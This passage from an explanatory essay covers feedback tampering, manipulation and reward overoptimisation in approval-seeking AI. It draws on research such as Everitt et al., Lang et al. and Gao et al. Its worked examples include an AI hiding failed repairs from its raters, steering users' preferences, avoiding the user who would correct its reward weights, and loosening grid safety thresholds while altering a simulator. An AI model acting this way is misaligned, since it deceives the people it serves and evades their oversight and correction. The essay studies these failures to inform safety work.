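6. How reports are combined: if 900 residents give a 9 and 100 give a 0, switching from the average to the median would look like a technical improvement, but the result would be 9 and the unhappy residents would vanish from it.
7. What the AI does in response: it can answer every complaint within the hour, apologise, and leave the pipes alone.

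Changing the formula or sending apologies instead of repairs doesn't alter the original ratings, so neither is feedback tampering in the strict sense. But both weaken the connection between what people think and what the AI does.

### Finding an incentive in a diagram

Researchers can look for opportunities like these by drawing a causal influence diagram, a picture of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the AI's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. Dotted arrows into a square show what the AI knows when it decides. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out when an AI has an instrumental goal of tampering, meaning that it can tamper and that doing so would raise its reward.

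The method is to follow the arrows. An AI can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. The settlement contains at least two such paths:

- action → water → observations → beliefs → rating
- action → beliefs → rating

The designers intended only the longer path. The shorter one bypasses the water, so the AI may have a reason to influence the residents' beliefs directly.

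Another rule is that if something affects the reward only through the AI's later decisions, the AI's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The human's answer in the off-switch game is an example, because the robot benefits from the answer only by acting on it.

These diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another, not how strongly. The conclusions also depend on the designers having drawn every arrow. If they forgot that the AI writes the settlement's newsletter, the diagram would show the AI's actions affecting the residents' beliefs only through the water, and the designers would wrongly conclude that they were safe.

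### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues apply the method to a gridworld, a board on which an AI moves one square at a time and pushes objects. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, so the intended score is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The score the AI receives depends on two weights, one for diamonds and one for rocks, each of which can be +1 or −1. The weights start out wrong, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. One square represents the user, who corrects both weights if the AI passes over it. Two other squares let the AI flip the weights itself.

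An AI that maximises the score it will receive sets both weights to +1 and collects everything. If it delivers one rock and one diamond, it gets 2 points for a result the designers would score as 0. In the diagram, the tampering path runs from the AI's move to the weights and then to the score.

The remedy is for the AI to judge its plans by its present reward function, which is also how Demski's observation-utility agents avoid tampering with their own scoring. Everitt and colleagues show that this can still go wrong if the AI takes account of how a change in its weights would affect its later behaviour. Such an AI foresees that after meeting the user it would start collecting diamonds, which is a loss by its present weights. It therefore collects rocks and avoids the user, which prevents anyone from correcting its weights even though it hasn't altered them itself.

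The alternative is an AI that plans as if it would always keep using its current weights. It has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the other squares, so the user corrects it on its way and it then collects diamonds. However, it also won't protect a correct reward function from accidents. The result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the AI's own actions. If other people could inspect the reward function, the AI might benefit from changing it, for example to convince them that it would cooperate.

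Two other designs treat the user as a source of information. A direct-learning AI tries to maximise what the user really wants and treats the user's corrections as evidence about it, so it goes to the user as soon as it can. A counterfactual AI works out which weights the user would have chosen if the AI had followed a harmless fixed policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then pursues those. Neither gains by changing what it infers the user wants, but both may have an incentive to learn it faster, and Everitt and colleagues warn that this could include forcefully interrogating the user. The direct-learning AI also needs a formula that relates the user's answers to their wishes. If that formula is based on people answering freely, the AI will misread the answers of people it has influenced.

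In the gridworld, the reward function is a pair of numbers. In the settlement, it might be "the average rating that residents give at the end of the month". With a rule like that, the remedy doesn't solve Demski's hard problem of wireheading, because an AI can still gain by changing the residents without touching the rule. A rule that mentioned only the amount of lead in the water would remove this incentive. But the designers would then have to write down everything else that mattered to people, and they chose ratings because they couldn't write all of that down.

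Everitt and colleagues also consider tampering with the information that a reward function receives. In another version of the game, the AI can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and its reward function counts the pictures as diamonds. They propose rewarding the AI according to what it believes is on the board, since an AI that can predict its future observations has reason to track the real diamonds. For the settlement, this would mean rating the AI on its best estimate of the lead level rather than on the figures it publishes. Residents would need a reliable way to read that estimate, or the AI could exploit their misreadings.

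### Users whose preferences can change

A recommender system, which chooses what people see on a social media or news site, gets its reward from people's reactions and can also change what they react to. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, add a circle for the user's hidden preferences to the causal influence diagram. They show why it is needed with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Reading articles can also change a person's interests, so arrows run from each recommendation to the user's later preferences, and from those preferences to later clicks and rewards.

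Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences. The system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations couldn't change preferences.

This comparison is a precise test, but researchers can run it only in a simulation or with a good model of the users. It also detects harmless influence. A music service that recommended jazz because a listener would gradually come to love it would count as exploiting user tampering.

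They then simulated a system that makes 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Showing users articles from the opposing side makes them more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking on articles from their own side to a maximum of 75%. The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out a user's politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles that they were unlikely to click on, because this made them more likely to click on left-wing articles afterwards. It exploited all the simulated users except the centrist.

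Some invented figures show how this can increase clicks. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate would get 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the maximum, they would get 0.8 clicks and the other 22 recommendations would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, based loosely on social media research. The simulation therefore shows that a standard learning method can find and use such an effect, but not how large the effect is in real people.

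Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for reward tampering don't work for recommenders. Those remedies assume that a user's true wishes affect what happens next only through the AI, but a recommender learns only because users' preferences affect their clicks. The most promising remedy is to model a person's preferences at the start and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts. This removes the incentive to change the person's preferences, but the system keeps serving the old ones even if the person develops a new interest on their own. An approval-directed agent tied to people's opinions on a fixed date has the same problem.

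### Judges who see only part of what happens

An AI can also gain from misleading people without changing their preferences, if they can't see everything it does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF when human evaluators see only part of what happened. In the paper's model, the evaluator uses the available evidence to form a belief about the rest, then prefers whichever outcome seems better given that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it trains the AI to do what looks best to the evaluator.

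One possible outcome is what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, in which the AI makes people overestimate its results more than they would if it behaved optimally, and its apparent performance improves. Suppose the settlement's AI can try to repair a pump overnight, and the residents read only its log. A successful repair is worth 6 to them and leaving the pump alone is worth 0. A failed repair is worth −4, or −5 if the AI hides the failure, because nobody then prepares for a shortage. The repair works half the time. When the log is blank, the residents think there is a 20% chance that the AI hid a failure and an 80% chance that it did nothing, so they value a blank log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

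| What the AI does | Real value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pump alone | 0 | −1 |
| Tries, and logs any failure | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides any failure | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Training on the residents' judgements favours hiding failures, although logging them would be better for everyone. Hiding looks better as long as the residents think there is less than an 80% chance that a blank log conceals a failure.

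The other result is overjustification, in which the AI gets people to underestimate its work less but leaves them worse off. Suppose maintaining the filters is worth 5, or 4 if the AI also produces a long report that takes up everyone's evening. Without a report, the residents think the AI is equally likely to have done the work or nothing. Quiet maintenance then looks worth only 2.5, so the AI writes the report and the residents lose 1. If they trusted the AI more and were 90% sure that silence meant the work had been done, silence would look worth 4.5 whether or not the AI had done anything, and the ratings would give it no reason to maintain the filters.

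Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the best available behaviour doesn't look best to the evaluator and RLHF settles on something worse. The chosen behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger than for the best behaviour. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the chosen behaviour must have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparison data and that the same events always produce the same evidence.

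A test of the theory used a simulated evaluator and an AI that installs software and can suppress error messages. The AI switched between honest and deceptive behaviour exactly where the mathematics predicted. But the evaluator's suspicion didn't always help. When the evaluator was 90% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure, the AI attempted an installation it should have skipped.

One remedy is to give the learning system a description of what the evaluator believes after seeing each log, so that it can infer their preferences from their choices. In the simulations, this led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the AI had been ready to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices gave too little information about how much they would mind this.

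The remedy also requires someone to know what people believe, and beliefs can differ from person to person. The theory assumes that the AI cannot talk to the evaluator and that the evaluator's values stay fixed, so it covers only part of what a superintelligence could do.

### Where manipulation begins

Taken literally, the definition of feedback tampering used so far includes some honest behaviour. Suppose a false rumour that the water is poisoned lowers the average rating to 3. The AI publishes genuine test results, and the rating returns to 7 although the water hasn't changed. Lang and colleagues distinguish underestimates from overestimates. The test results correct an underestimate of the water's quality, whereas reassuring people about water that really contains lead creates an overestimate. But this distinction works only where there is a true value to compare people's beliefs with.

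Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, compare definitions of manipulation and find that they draw on four criteria:

- Incentive: influencing people would increase the AI's reward. An AI may fail to act on an incentive, however, and one behaving at random could mislead people without having any.
- Intent: its behaviour makes sense as the result of planning how to affect some objective. This doesn't require a human-like mind. Researchers could change the situation and see whether the AI adapts so as to keep its influence, but they don't agree on how to measure intent.
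- Covertness: people don't know how the AI is trying to change them. It's unclear how much they would have to know, since few people understand how any complex AI system works.
- Harm: the influence leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been. Choosing what to compare it with is difficult, because people change anyway and many changes are good for them.

Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness. If a person knows about an attempt to influence them, the researchers call it persuasion when the person accepts it and coercion when they don't. They are less sure that manipulation requires harm. When a country makes organ donation the default, many more people are registered as donors, partly because changing the default takes effort. Some people would call that a beneficial manipulation, while others would say it harms people by bypassing their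 judgement.

The approval-seeking AI clearly has an incentive and could easily have intent, but whether it acts covertly depends on what has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests ways of warning users about manipulation, defines it as covertly steering people towards an objective that is hidden from them. The residents may know that their AI wants high ratings, so little of what it does would be manipulation by that definition. Carroll and colleagues' definition depends on whether people know how the AI is influencing them, and would count the flushed taps. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), an analysis of the terms used in European law, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. It would backfire with the stories praising cheerful endurance, since the AI could publish them openly and explain why.

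### Misleading people with true statements

None of the four criteria requires a lie. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that true statements, presented in the right order, can convince people of far too many things. An AI might therefore win people's honest approval for a bad plan without deceiving them in a narrow sense.

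The effect can be large even on someone who reasons correctly from what they are told. Suppose 1% of water tests fail if the settlement's pipes are sound and 20% fail if they are corroded, and a resident thinks the two are equally likely. The AI shows the resident ten genuine tests, all of which passed. If the tests were a random sample, the chance of ten passes would be about 90% with sound pipes and 11% with corroded ones, so the resident should become about 89% confident that the pipes are sound. But if the AI picked ten passes from hundreds of results, it could have done so whether the pipes were sound or corroded, so the resident should still be at 50%.

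Steiner's argument depends on people failing to allow for how the AI chose its evidence. A resident who knew about the selection could ignore the ten tests or ask to see every failure. That defence works for water tests because the resident knows what to ask for, but less well for an unfamiliar plan with thousands of consequences. A resident who discounted everything the AI said would also learn nothing from its honest reports.

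People could instead ask the AI which questions they would later regret not asking. This helps only if the AI's idea of an important omission matches theirs. Almost any statement makes some of a listener's beliefs more accurate and others less so, so an AI can't avoid every misleading impression. It has to judge which ones matter, and that already requires a good understanding of human values.

Steiner adds that the AI need not be planning to mislead anyone. If developers generate many plans and keep the ones that people approve of most, they will tend to select plans that happen to be persuasive. The same applies if they train many AIs and release the one that impresses its auditors. The result could be an AI that openly wants something people approve of but would later regret, as King Midas regretted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

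Steiner argues that others can still call a plan bad when people honestly approve of it, because approval at one moment is only one sign of what those people value. Other signs include how they behave, what they conclude on reflection, what their communities think and whether they still approve later. As Goodhart's law would predict, selecting hard for present approval can favor plans that win approval now but conflict with the other signs. Steiner concedes that no group of AI safety researchers proposes to rely on honesty and approval alone, so he is criticizing a general faith in human oversight.

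An AI that selects what people hear also affects the instructions they give it. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that does exactly what its overseer tells it but selects the information the overseer receives. An observer would see the AI obeying a human's decision, although the AI had largely determined that decision.

### The superintelligent messiah

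An adviser can mislead people even if it hides nothing and believes everything it says. Writers on alignment have discussed this using the example of a superintelligent messiah who sincerely tries to help his followers. They know he is sincere, and he would stop if they told him to. If he is extremely persuasive and wrong about something important, they will come to share his mistake and direct him based on it.

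In one version of the case, people follow such an AI into a life of artificial bliss and never think about the suffering of animals, which they would have cared about if they had. In the settlement, an AI might become convinced that contentment is all that matters in a life and get the residents to agree. Their ratings and votes would then be sincere and uncoerced. Because the AI would not be acting covertly, Carroll and colleagues would probably call this persuasion, although it would corrupt the residents' feedback as thoroughly as a lie.

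A critic of the example argued that obedience still helps a great deal. If the messiah's advice killed a few followers, the others could order him to stop, and an AI that believed it was doing good would have little reason to hide its actions. People would then be relying on their own wisdom rather than the AI's. The writer who proposed the example accepted much of this and agreed that an obedient AI probably wouldn't kill everyone. But humanity could survive and still waste most of the good the future might have contained.

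This exchange narrows the danger to mistakes that people cannot recognise from the results. A superintelligence is unlikely to be sincerely wrong for long about whether water contains lead, because it can test the water, but it could be wrong for much longer about what makes a life good, because no similar test exists.

The critic also suggested limiting the AI's abilities or confining it to a narrow field. The writer thought limits were more promising than he had first assumed, but he had trouble imagining an AI that could understand people well enough to defer to them and be superhuman at engineering without also being superhuman at persuasion.

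### Whether anyone can define manipulation

Developers could avoid many of these problems if they could tell an AI precisely what manipulation is and forbid it. Steven Byrnes looks for such a definition in his May 2026 post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and concludes that there probably isn't one, or at least not one that would help with alignment. He thinks the same about empowerment (people's power to achieve what they want) and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down).

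In Byrnes's example, Bob lies about what a button does and someone else presses it. People intuitively trace the action to Bob's free will instead of the other person's. Byrnes argues that this intuition treats a free choice as having no earlier cause. But people's deepest desires depend on their biology and surroundings, and the better an AI could predict people, the less use it would have for the distinction between influences that respect their free will and those that override it. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

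He then goes through possible definitions. The researcher Max Harms offers one as a stopgap. It compares what a person values with what they would have valued if the AI had done nothing, and penalises any difference. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that the rule concerns ultimate values rather than plans. An AI could tell someone that a shop was closed, but it shouldn't tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs to change how much they cared about pigs. Byrnes then noted that he might have overstated his objection, though he doesn't know how to build Harms's distinction into the brain-like AI he studies. The rule would stop the settlement's AI from teaching people to value their health less, but also from helping them improve their values.

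An AI could also provide information without caring what people conclude. Byrnes thinks such an AI would teach poorly, since explaining something new and unintuitive requires caring whether the listener understands. One reader suggested that the AI could try to help people understand all the evidence and arguments without aiming for a particular verdict. That answers much of Byrnes's objection, but someone would still have to check that the AI was explaining the arguments on every side.

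A simpler approach is to tell an obedient AI to avoid anything its user would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. Some readers thought this would be good enough. Another reader imagined an AI that also wanted a future full of pink ponies. It would look for tactics that promote ponies but that the user wouldn't consider manipulation, or for ways to keep the user from asking. A defender of the approach replied that if an honest, obedient AI can talk someone into such a future, that person must like it quite a lot. The two disagree about whether the person's judgment before or after the conversation should count. Byrnes has a related worry that an AI could gradually shift a whole culture's idea of what is acceptable.

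The alignment researcher John Wentworth defended the hope that manipulation can be defined precisely. He argued that a general intelligence solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and that the part working on one of these could often do better at it by taking over the other parts. Any working mind must therefore have some way to prevent this, he said, which might be a natural form of non-manipulation. Byrnes replied that the human mind isn't made of separate agents, and that people generally keep their larger goals in mind while they work on a smaller one. Wentworth answered that people often lose sight of their larger goals. He admitted that his argument gives a reason to think the principle exists but doesn't identify it.

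Other readers objected that many cases are clear without a general definition. One described deception as telling people falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give them false beliefs, which they then act on to the deceiver's advantage. That description covers the flushed taps and the hidden pump failures without mentioning free will. The dispute matters more when the influence is on what people value. If the settlement's residents came to care less about their health after years of stories about cheerful endurance, they could still test the water for lead, but they would have no test for how much the lead ought to bother them.

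## How much harm can coexist with high approval

An AI can earn high ratings and do great harm without influencing anyone's judgement. It only has to move resources from things people don't rate to things they do. In the settlement, 1,000 residents could become very comfortable in ways that harm beings who never rate the AI. Any limit on that harm has to come from how bad the neglected things can get and how hard the AI optimizes, not from the ratings.

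### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves two theorems about goals that cover only part of what people care about. In its model, the world has several attributes and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the AI can increase one attribute only by reducing another. People give the AI a fixed goal that omits at least one attribute, and it pursues that goal as far as it can.

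If the AI's changes to the world settle into a final state, every attribute omitted from its goal ends at its lowest possible value. This follows because, if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could take a little more from it, use that to increase something in its goal and score higher, so the state would not be final.

The second theorem shows that the AI will eventually push people below any level of utility, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every method of optimisation and every choice of which attributes to mention. The theorem assumes that moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can make it undesirable, because each further gain in one attribute then requires giving up more than it is worth.

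Suppose the settlement's AI divides 100 units of effort between the residents' comfort (*c*) and the welfare of the conscious digital workers who run the settlement's services (*w*). Only comfort affects the ratings, so the proxy is √*c*. The true value is √*c* + √*w*, which counts both groups equally, with diminishing returns for each.

| Effort on comfort / workers | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
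| 20 / 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 / 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 99 / 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 / 0 | 10 | 10 |

An AI that starts at a 20/80 split improves things by pursuing comfort until the split is even. After that, the proxy rises from 7.1 to 10 while the true value falls from 14.1 to 10. The last unit of effort does the most damage for the least gain, because it adds only 0.05 to the proxy and takes away everything the workers had left.

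Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar curve for a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they put only revenue and engagement in the AI's goal because those are easier to measure. Total value rises at first and then drops below where it started. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the goal.

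Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find ways to avoid the loss. If the AI could hold every omitted attribute at its present level, any gain in the proxy would be a real gain. Or people could keep changing the goal to name whatever needs attention most. At 80/20, another unit of effort would do about twice as much for the workers as for the residents, so people would tell the AI to look after the workers. This works only if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. People also have to notice the workers' condition, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the AI must not hinder people when they adjust its goal. An AI pursuing high comfort ratings might make it harder for people to do either.

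### When welfare can fall below zero

In the table, the true value never falls below 10 because the workers' welfare stops at zero. But welfare can be negative, since a life can be worse than no life at all. Suppose the AI can get extra effort from the workers by making them suffer, perhaps by denying them rest, and each unit of welfare below zero adds one unit of comfort and counts as one point of harm. The AI can then set *w* to −21 and *c* to 121, which raises the proxy from 10 to 11 and lowers the true value from 10 to −10. Raising the proxy to 12 would require *w* = −44 and lower the true value to −32.

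The result depends heavily on how harm adds up. If suffering had diminishing returns too, so that −21 counted as −√21, the true value at a proxy of 11 would be 6.4. As the AI increased the workers' suffering without limit, the total would approach zero but never fall below it, so this case doesn't meet the condition of the second theorem. But it is hard to defend the idea that extra suffering matters less because there is already a lot of it, particularly when it falls on additional minds.

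A rating scale with a maximum gives some protection. If 100 units of comfort were enough for a perfect 10, an AI that cared only about the rating would gain nothing by exploiting the workers further. The protection would weaken if residents got used to comfort, because a 10 would then require more comfort every year.

### Overoptimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

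They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. They measured how far its answers had moved from the original ones by a distance *d*, the square root of a standard statistical quantity called the KL divergence. The gold scores fitted these curves:

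- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α mainly sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Beyond the return point on either curve, the optimised language model has a lower gold score than the original.

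Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the decline. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

Later researchers found the pattern in other settings, but not everywhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues paired true goals with imperfect proxies in thousands of small simulated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. In their geometric explanation, the AI's possible behaviours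 form a shape with flat sides, and at first the AI can move in a direction that raises both the proxy and the true reward. When it reaches a side, it has to turn, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. They prove that stopping early enough avoids the fall. The 19.3% depends on the environments and proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems.

More preference data raises the best achievable gain, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that this gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, unless a limit on how far the model may move stops it first. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log *M*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Their formula fitted the experiments well,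 though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy model.

Fresh feedback helps too. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model in *k* rounds should raise the final score by an amount proportional to log *k*, so each round should add less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as slowing overoptimisation, with diminishing gains.

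Experiments with a gold model measure the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between what judges say and what is good for them, which an approval-seeking superintelligence could also exploit. This second gap can appear even in simple tasks. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a project in which labellers rewarded copied summaries, and says that their preferences "did not always match our own". Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may no longer hold once AI systems can actively manipulate the proxy, which the models they tested were too weak to do.

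### When the gap stays small

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so choosing the highest-scoring answer still chooses the best one. With other proxies, the true reward can fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

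Random errors can be fairly harmless. Suppose each plan's proxy score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Plans that score 6 points above the mean then have true values 3 points above the mean, on average. Only half of the apparent gain is real, but plans with higher scores are still better on average.

The outcome can be much worse if extreme errors are more common. Heights have a light-tailed distribution, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Wealth has a heavy-tailed one, so a single person can own more than millions of others. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, stronger optimisation can keep increasing true value without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, an AI can get an enormous score with no more true value than it started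 with, because the highest scores come mostly from huge errors. They tested two open reward models, which appeared to be light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are unrelated to true value.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a "weak" form of the law, in which optimising a measure too far is useless, from a "strong" form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the measure's errors to be related to true value. If both follow bell curves and true value varies more than the error, true value keeps rising as the measure is optimised, even though the measure becomes nearly useless for comparing the best-scoring options. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors tend to occur where true value is smallest, so pushing the measure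 up drives true value to its minimum.

Manipulation could produce errors of that second kind, because an AI has the most to hide when things are going worst. If it covers up failed pumps and leaves working ones alone, the residents will most overestimate the pumps in the worst condition.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable AI pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers give it an enormous amount of information about what they want. The goal has to cover a huge number of alternatives, because any single safe outcome it describes might turn out to be unattainable. In the paper's example, an AI that manages software for an electricity grid has to reduce outages and pass simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns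 and then alters the simulator, so its scores improve while the risk of a major blackout grows.

The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, which makes the designers' task harder than it usually is. A second version lets the AI generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an AI with limited capability can do better than no AI, even with little information about what people want. The electricity company could block the AI's trick after learning about it, but could not list all the other possible tricks in advance because there would be too many.

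### Suffering that ratings miss

The settlement's average rating stays the same whether a thousand digital workers are suffering or a trillion. Animals and people who haven't been born yet are in the same position. The residents could speak up for them, but only if they knew and cared about what was happening.

Tomasik's Reducing Suffering essay on near misses describes a present-day example. Some Buddhists traditionally free captive animals as an act of mercy, and the practice has become a business. Hunters trap birds, often keep them in appalling conditions, and sell them to people who want to release them. The hunters sometimes wait nearby to catch the birds again. The buyers see a bird fly away and have good reason to feel satisfied. The birds cannot complain, and the trade exists only because people care about animals. Tomasik nevertheless presumes that human concern for animals currently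 prevents more suffering than it causes.

Averaging can also hide people who do submit ratings, and more of them in a larger population. If 400 million of 8 billion people gave a 0 and everyone else gave a 10, the average would still be 9.5. A majority vote can hide a larger share, since an AI that satisfies 501 of 1,000 residents can survive the shutdown vote whatever it does to the other 499.

A reward model that gives each answer a single score has the same weakness, because the score doesn't show who disagreed or how strongly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labellers chose the best of four texts. Two labellers agreed 38% of the time when judging stories and 46% when judging summaries, compared with 25% for random choices. The researchers agreed with each other just over 60% of the time, so careless labelling probably explains part of the disagreement.

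Other suffering goes unreported because people can't remember it or don't recognise it. If a drug erased patients' memories of an operation without relieving their pain, they might still give the hospital a 10 the next morning. An AI optimising for those ratings would use whichever was cheaper, that drug or a real anaesthetic. Lead could harm a child for years before the parents noticed anything. A single rating also has to cover a person's whole life, so a resident who is well fed but desperately lonely might give a 7. The 2019 researchers met a milder version of this problem when labellers struggled to compare summaries with different faults. They suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of choosing the better one.

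### When disapproval becomes the target

Honest judgements can also make an AI worse. The sign-reversal bug in OpenAI's 2019 story-writing experiment rewarded the model for writing what labellers disliked, so the more clearly they objected to something, the more of it the model learned to write.

In correct training, the ideal model multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to natural language. The bug in effect changed this to e^(−*r*/β). Suppose two texts are equally likely at first, their rewards differ by 2, and β is 1. The correct model writes the better text about seven times as often as the worse one, and the bug reverses that ratio.

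*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a question on an online forum, cites the incident in discussing outcomes worse than death, which the poster had thought would take "some form of negative miracle". The bug shows that an ordinary coding mistake can make a system pursue what people most dislike. It happened once, in a research model, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the same mistake would be in a more advanced system with more safeguards.

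A complete reversal of an AI's values would produce terrible ratings unless the AI also controlled or corrupted them, but a partial reversal could coexist with high approval. If an AI valued the residents' comfort but had the wrong sign for the workers' welfare, it would deliberately make the workers suffer, and the residents might still give it a 10.

### How severe the harm could be

The worst outcome would probably be a superintelligence that deliberately pursues the opposite of what people want. Marklund and colleagues note that this would typically be far worse than pursuing an unrelated goal. Tomasik thinks that SignFlip, or more realistic failures like it, could be devastating enough to make near misses the most dangerous kind of failure, even if they were very unlikely.

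Tomasik is much less sure about other near misses. An AI that had learned most human values might have learned that people especially object to torture or to being eaten alive. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds could therefore fill the universe with depressed minds but spare them the most extreme pain, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to spare minds that pain. Even an AI that copied human values exactly might cause suffering, because human values include cruelty. Tomasik mentions religious beliefs in eternal torture and the pleasure people take in their enemies' misfortunes.

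In the settlement, a little concern for the workers could help a lot. Suppose the residents know how the workers live and give their welfare half the weight it deserves, so that the proxy is √*c* + 0.5√*w*. The AI then chooses 80/20, which gives a true value of 13.4, close to the maximum of 14.1. With only a tenth of the proper weight, the workers get just one unit of effort. Even so, the AI would not push their welfare below zero if each unit of suffering counts as a full point of harm before weighting, because each unit would lower the proxy by 0.1 and add less than 0.05 through the residents' comfort. Concern this weak prevents exploitation but not neglect, and it has no effect if the AI can keep the workers' condition secret.

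Residents who rate the AI have stronger protection. An AI that wants their sincere approval loses some of it whenever it causes them pain that they notice, remember and blame on the AI. Torturing them would be an inefficient way to earn high ratings, unless changing their reactions was easier than treating them well. So an AI that seeks approval seems less likely to inflict the worst treatment on its raters than an AI that doesn't care what they think.

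This argument is weaker for an unpopular minority. Suppose again that 900 residents give a 9 and 100 give a 0. The 100 can't lower their ratings any further, so treating them worse wouldn't reduce the AI's average rating. If the majority enjoyed seeing them punished and raised their own ratings to 9.5, the average would rise from 8.1 to 8.55, giving an AI that wanted approval a reason to be cruel to the minority.

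The greatest harm could fall on workers who give no ratings, and its scale would depend on how many of them the AI created. Keeping 1,000 residents comfortable might take few workers, but an AI might create trillions of easily pleased creatures to raise its total approval, and serving them could take far more. If machines that feel nothing could do the same work with fewer resources, an AI optimizing only for approval would have no reason to create workers who suffer.

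## What experiments and usage data show

Researchers can't test the scenario on a superintelligence, but they have tested parts of it on language models. Some rewarded models for gaining approval and recorded what the models learned to do to get it. Others studied how people rate the models they already use. Each study covers only one or two steps of the scenario.

### Users who reward bad advice

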